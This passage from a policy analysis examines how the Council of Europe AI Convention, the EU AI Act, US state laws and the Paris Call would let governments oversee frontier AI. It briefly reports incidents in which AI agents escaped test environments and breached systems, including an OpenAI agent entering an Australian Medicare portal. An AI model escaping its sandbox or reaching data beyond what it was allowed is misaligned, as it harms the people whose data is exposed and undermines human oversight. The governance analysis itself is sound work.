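A government that wanted to oversee these companies would have to be able to examine a model before release, learn quickly of serious incidents and stop a release. Most governments cannot test every model themselves, so they would also need one another's results. The July break-ins suggest that they need some authority over models still in testing too. The AI Convention covers this list unevenly:

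| What oversight needs | What the AI Convention contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can examine a model before release | Parties must require testing before first use "where appropriate" (Article 16), but officials need not take part | Permits |
| Companies report serious incidents quickly | Parties' measures must include monitoring and documentation of risks (Article 16), with no deadline and no duty to report incidents to an authority | Permits |
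| Officials can stop or withdraw a model | A Party must consider banning uses that it regards as incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Article 16) | Permits |
| Governments share evaluations | Parties must exchange relevant information "as appropriate" (Article 25) | Requires, loosely |
| Officials can oversee models still in testing | Article 3 excludes most research and development | Mostly omits |
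| Outsiders can check what a Party reports | Nothing | Omits |

Permission to regulate frontier AI adds little, because any state can regulate its own companies without a treaty. The Council of Europe convention's duty to exchange information adds more. It covers risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector, and the convention's exclusion for research and development does not apply to it. The duty therefore covers models that most of the treaty does not, although governments can share only what they know.

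In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If Australia and the United States had both been Parties to the AI convention, Article 25 would probably have covered the incident. But it would have sped up the warning only if OpenAI had told the US government first, which the convention does not require companies to do.

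The exclusion for research does not cover tests that could interfere with human rights. These arguably include a test from which a model can escape and reach strangers' data. The company could respond that it had built the test environment to prevent this, and each Party would decide for itself whether the exclusion applies.

The convention also approaches harm through human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would threaten the right to life, so a Party could bring that risk under Article 16, but could also leave it out of its tests. The preamble only encourages attention to wider risks, and its examples are health, the environment and employment.

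### Which mechanisms carry over

The Budapest Convention had its best-documented effect as a model law. Parliaments could copy its offences into a penal code, and dozens did so without joining. The AI Convention has no clause that a parliament could copy this way, and fewer parliaments need one. Every state had a use for the Budapest offences because anyone can commit cybercrime from any country, but only a few states host frontier developers. Legislators in those states already have other models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act borrows heavily from California's SB 53, and neither drew on a treaty. Data protection took a similar course once the EU had a detailed law for others to imitate.

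The T-CY also gave prosecutors a place to meet their foreign counterparts. The Conference of the Parties could do the same, with more secure funding, but for frontier AI the most important people to bring together are the technical staff who test models. Several governments' AI institutes already work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Conference could add a forum where countries without such an institute question those that have one. China would be absent, and the United States would be at most an observer until it ratified.

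A channel between police forces survived without penalties because each member gains from it, and part of it is already available for AI incidents. The United States and Australia are both Parties to the Budapest Convention, so if a model running in one country breaks into a server in the other, investigators can ask for the logs to be preserved. However, they need a crime to investigate, and the convention's offences require intent, so there may be no crime if the company did not mean its model to break in.

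Alerts about incidents look more promising. If a model escapes a common type of test environment, a warning helps every government that receives it and does the sender little harm beyond embarrassing a company. This resembles the coordination problems on which Downs and colleagues expect states to cooperate without penalties. But senders gain less than they do in police cooperation, because countries with no frontier developer have fewer warnings to send in return, and the senders may lose interest in sharing.

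Help with legislation carries over least to frontier AI. C-PROC helped governments that wanted a law but lacked the drafters or the money, and the US and Chinese governments have both. A health ministry in a poorer country might well want help judging whether a model is safe for its hospitals, but that advice would not affect how anyone builds the model.

### Restraint when a rival may race

Stopping a release is harder to arrange, because a government that stops its own company bears the loss while foreign companies take the customers. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each country scored 3 if both restrained their companies and 1 if neither did. If only one did, it scored 0 and the other scored 5.

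The calculation changes if unrestrained development endangers everyone. Suppose that whenever at least one country lets its companies race, there is a probability *p* of an accident that costs each country 20. A country that races alone can then expect 5 − 20*p*. If *p* is above 10%, that is less than the 3 it gets from joint restraint, so neither country has a reason to cheat and no penalty is needed. But if both are already racing, a country that stops alone faces the same accident risk and gets −20*p* instead of 1 − 20*p*. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after hunters who catch a stag only if all of them keep their positions.

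In a stag hunt, a government mainly needs assurance that the other side is holding back. If it puts the danger at 5%, it expects a payoff of 4 from racing alone and is back in the prisoner's dilemma, where it will hold back only if it fears a penalty. So governments that take the danger seriously could manage with good verification, while sceptical ones would need sanctions, and the AI Convention has neither.

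The AI convention also lacks the states that matter most for frontier AI. According to the Council of Europe's list of signatories, the United States has not ratified it, and China is not on the list. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that negotiations among many states weaken a treaty's text. If they are right, the few governments that host the developers could agree on stricter terms among themselves than the Council's 46 members and eleven outside states could.

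### Reviews that take years and models that change in months

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. Those two points imply a doubling every 4.2 months, which is close to METR's figure given the change of tasks.

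At METR's pace, task length would grow by the following amounts while treaty bodies and regulators did their work:

| Process | Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| T-CY review of computer searches, from questionnaire to report | 24 months | About 100 times |
| Time the T-CY gave Parties to act on that report | 18 months | 32 times |
| AI Convention, from opening to first ratification | 20 months | About 50 times |
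| AI Convention, from becoming a Party to the deadline for a first report | 24 months | About 100 times |
| Incident report under California's SB 53 | 15 days | 10% |
| Incident report under New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 2% |

The pace may not last, and a model that handles tasks a hundred times longer is not a hundred times more dangerous. Some rules also stay useful as models change, such as a police power to search computers or a duty to report incidents within three days. Rules that name a test, a threshold or a list of dangerous abilities go out of date quickly. If the Conference asked governments in 2027 how they tested models and published the answers in 2029, it would probably describe tests that nobody used any more.

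This is a reason to put stable duties in the treaty and leave the tests to a body that can revise them often. The T-CY has done something like this with guidance notes, in which the Parties agree how the 2001 text applies to newer threats such as botnets and ransomware. The Conference could do the same through its power to recommend interpretations, which, unlike an amendment, does not need every Party's consent. But guidance notes explain existing duties, so the Conference could not use one to create a duty to give officials access to a model.

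### What the convention adds to laws with penalties

The EU already imposes such duties. Under the AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable models) must evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* summarises. They must also notify the European Commission once they know they are developing such a model.

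Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, ask for access to a model, order a company to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the market. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* adds that the office will try technical dialogue with companies first and use its other powers where that is not enough. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and the postponement of the rules on high-risk systems did not affect these powers.

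The method resembles the compliance through dialogue that Chayes and Chayes favour, except that it is backed by the threat of a fine. After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, which the Commission made public in October. Faisal, citing a Bloomberg report, writes that the Commission could open its first formal cases in December or January. That would be about half a year from incident to case, whereas a T-CY review took two years and imposed no penalties.

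However, the Act may not cover these incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers dispute how far it applies. This is presumably because the Act regulates models that companies put on the EU market, while these models were being tested in-house. The EU's declaration under the AI Convention has the same limit. The EU AI Office may also be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

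American law on frontier AI comes mainly from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. Its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), while the EU's maximum for a company with revenue of $20 billion would be $600 million. Neither state law lets officials examine a model before release or block it.

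The AI Convention adds no duty for the EU that the EU's AI Act lacks. It could require even less of the United States, because of the one reservation it allows. Under that reservation, a federal state can ratify on terms that bind its central government but oblige it only to inform its regions of the treaty and encourage them to act. The United States could ratify without placing any duty on California or New York, and still list their laws in its report as American measures. If Congress later overrode those laws, the United States would have fewer measures to report, but this would be hard to call a breach because the drafters accept voluntary measures.

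The convention could add something only in signatories that have no frontier AI law. Within two years of joining, a government would have to tell the other parties in writing how it addresses the risks from private companies. A civil servant who wanted a frontier AI law could use that deadline to raise the matter with ministers, much as Simmons describes. The effect would be small, and it would depend on somebody in the country already wanting the law.

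### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced a declaration on advanced AI, published in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration is not binding, and it is far more specific about frontier AI than the convention.

Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to include ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to keep a shared public repository. Policymakers promised to give whistleblowers confidential channels. These commitments have many qualifications. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would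 help" with incidents.

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six states and ten companies. It leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, perhaps because they signed late, and includes the Japanese company Sakana AI, which the Dutch government's list does not. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, and it contains no shared limits on risk.

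Companies can sign a declaration but cannot join the AI Convention, which reaches them only through their governments. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore made commitments to foreign governments that their own government has not made. Earlier promises of this kind had a partial effect. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one. Guzman's theory suggests that the Paris Call might do better than vague treaty articles on publishing evaluations. Anyone can see whether a company has put its evaluations in a public repository, so failing to do so would hurt its reputation somewhat.

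The Paris Call lists the efforts it builds on, including the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and a meeting of the UN Security Council. It does not mention the AI Convention, although four of the nine states on the Dutch list (Canada, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom) have signed that treaty. Governments that discuss frontier AI evidently do not see the Council of Europe as the place to do so.

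### A later protocol

The AI Convention's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) proposes the same sequence, with a broad treaty followed by protocols on particular risks. A protocol has a practical advantage over an amendment because it binds the states that accept it without waiting for the rest.

Other framework treaties have varied widely in how long they took to produce a protocol in force. The ozone convention of 1985 led to the Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989. The Kyoto Protocol to the 1992 climate convention took effect in 2005, and the smuggling protocol to the 2003 tobacco convention in 2018. The Council's own Second Additional Protocol on cybercrime still lacked a fifth ratification after four years. The Montreal Protocol, which took effect fastest, restricted trade with states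 that stayed out.

A protocol limited to alerts might come into force even faster. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments wrote a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which opened for signature that September and came into force in October. It requires states to promptly notify others of accidents that could affect them across a border, and it sets no penalty. The subject was narrow, every government could imagine being downwind, and a disaster had just happened. An equivalent for AI would not have limited what any company builds, but the Australian government would have learned of the Medicare breach sooner, provided that American law had also required OpenAI to report it.

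### Market access tied to certification

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed using trade restrictions as the missing penalty. An international organisation would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify countries, rather than companies, that enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also withhold inputs such as specialised chips from them. The design borrows from the international bodies that oversee aviation and shipping and combat money laundering.

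The precedents in this field support Trager and colleagues' proposal to certify countries better than they support any other. Countries that the FATF listed changed their laws faster than comparable countries. EU adequacy decisions certify countries much as the proposal would, and losing one led the United States to change its surveillance rules, which no treaty had done.

Each time the EU's court struck down the arrangement for data transfers to the United States, the Commission approved a new one, because European companies wanted the transfers to continue. A certifier that depends on the country it is judging has a reason to be lenient, and it took a court to overrule the Commission. Dependence would be greater with frontier AI, because a government that refused to certify the United States would cut its own hospitals, software firms and armed forces off from many of the best models. The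 scheme would probably work for pressing a third country to adopt rules that the main producers already share, but it is much less likely to work against a main producer.

### Verification

Several researchers have asked how states could check one another's AI development. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that the chips used for training occasionally store a snapshot of the model. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would check whether the snapshots on a sample of chips matched it. Governments would also track who buys the chips, so that nobody could build up an unreported stock. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) compares ten methods. Some, such as satellite images and energy monitoring, need no cooperation from the country under suspicion. Others rely on inspections or on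 chips that report their location.

Past cases suggest that being able to see whether states comply matters as much as penalties. Inspectors could see a tanker's ballast tanks, and American officials could see the radar at Krasnoyarsk. But the T-CY had to rely on governments' own accounts of their requests for evidence, which were often flattering.

Counting chips would reveal a large secret training run but not whether a company tested its model honestly, and it becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with less computing power. Inspections also cost money and expose commercial secrets. Still, verification is what a government in a stag hunt needs, so it could be enough by itself if the main governments came to see the danger as high.

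### Treaties with conditions

A government that doubts frontier AI is dangerous may be willing to promise restraint that starts only if the danger appears. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which developers above a threshold of computing power would undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

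The AI Convention already contains a conditional duty, but its design is one to avoid, because Article 16 lets each Party decide for itself whether the condition for considering a ban is ever met. Scholefield and colleagues would give that decision to someone else, which is the part of their proposal that governments would find hardest to accept. Guzman's model also suggests that other governments would expect a state to break a conditional promise, because the state gives up little while the condition looks remote and then a great deal all at once when a company is about to release its best model.

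States can also make a treaty's entry into force depend on who joins. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and some, including the United States, never have. This protects each state from restraining itself alone, but it gives every state on the list a veto. The norm against testing took hold anyway, and in the quarter-century after the treaty opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea announced nuclear tests. But seismometers can detect almost any nuclear test, and no comparable instrument exists for AI.

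### A useful floor or a substitute for action

Supporters of the AI Convention can fairly say that vague treaties have later mattered in ways their drafters did not plan. Stoyanova's article on the convention argues that its principles can offer guidance as human rights standards develop. Convention 108 served that purpose. In 2008, the European Court of Human Rights drew on it when ruling that Britain could not indefinitely keep the DNA of people never convicted of a crime. Its 1981 principles also passed into EU law, which carries penalties. On this view, the AI Convention places little burden on states, obliges each Party to name an oversight body, and leaves everyone free to go further.

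Critics can reply that a weak treaty takes the place of a strong one. Hathaway suggested that ratifying relieves pressure on a government to change, and a minister facing demands for a frontier AI law could cite the convention in response. Convention 108 provides some evidence of delay. In 1981 the Commission of the European Communities recommended that member states ratify it and held back from legislating. Some had still not joined by 1990, when the Commission proposed the directive that became law in 1995. Without Convention 108, Europe might have had enforceable rules several years earlier, although the directive would have had less to build on.

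For frontier AI, the arguments that the convention displaces other measures and that it sets a floor are both weaker than they sound. The convention cannot have displaced the AI Act, which became law a month before the convention opened for signature, and governments are pursuing the Paris Call without reference to it. It also requires less than the EU, California and New York already do. It matters more for public authorities, where the text is firmer and a benefit claimant or visa applicant might one day cite it. If the convention does displace anything, it will probably do so in a country that has signed it and has no frontier law, and the evidence would appear in parliamentary debates there.

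### Expectations to the end of 2031

The AI convention will very probably (about 90%) be in force by the end of 2031. It needs four more ratifications, and 15 Council of Europe members have signed it. Convention 108 and the Budapest Convention both reached five ratifications in less time. If the AI convention still has fewer than five by the end of 2031, states are more reluctant to accept even undemanding promises on AI than the precedents suggest.

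Neither the United States nor China will probably become a Party to the AI convention (about 85% confidence). The United States took five years to ratify the Budapest Convention, even though its police wanted what that treaty offered, and it has never joined Convention 108. If either country joined the AI convention, it would be the most important development for the treaty since it opened for signature.

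There is roughly an 80% chance that the AI convention will not have led any country outside the EU to give its officials the power to stop the release of a frontier model. Some countries may well create that power for other reasons, so the date of a law would be weak evidence of the convention's influence. Stronger evidence would be a statute whose preamble or official explanation names the convention as a source, as Spain's did with the cybercrime convention when it adopted the power to preserve data.

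The least certain expectation is that the Parties will not have opened a protocol with specific duties for frontier developers. There is perhaps a one in four chance that they will have, mostly because a serious AI accident could push governments to act, as Chernobyl pushed them to agree on nuclear alerts. This expectation would be wrong if a protocol open for signature set a deadline for reporting incidents to other governments or gave officials a right to examine models before release.
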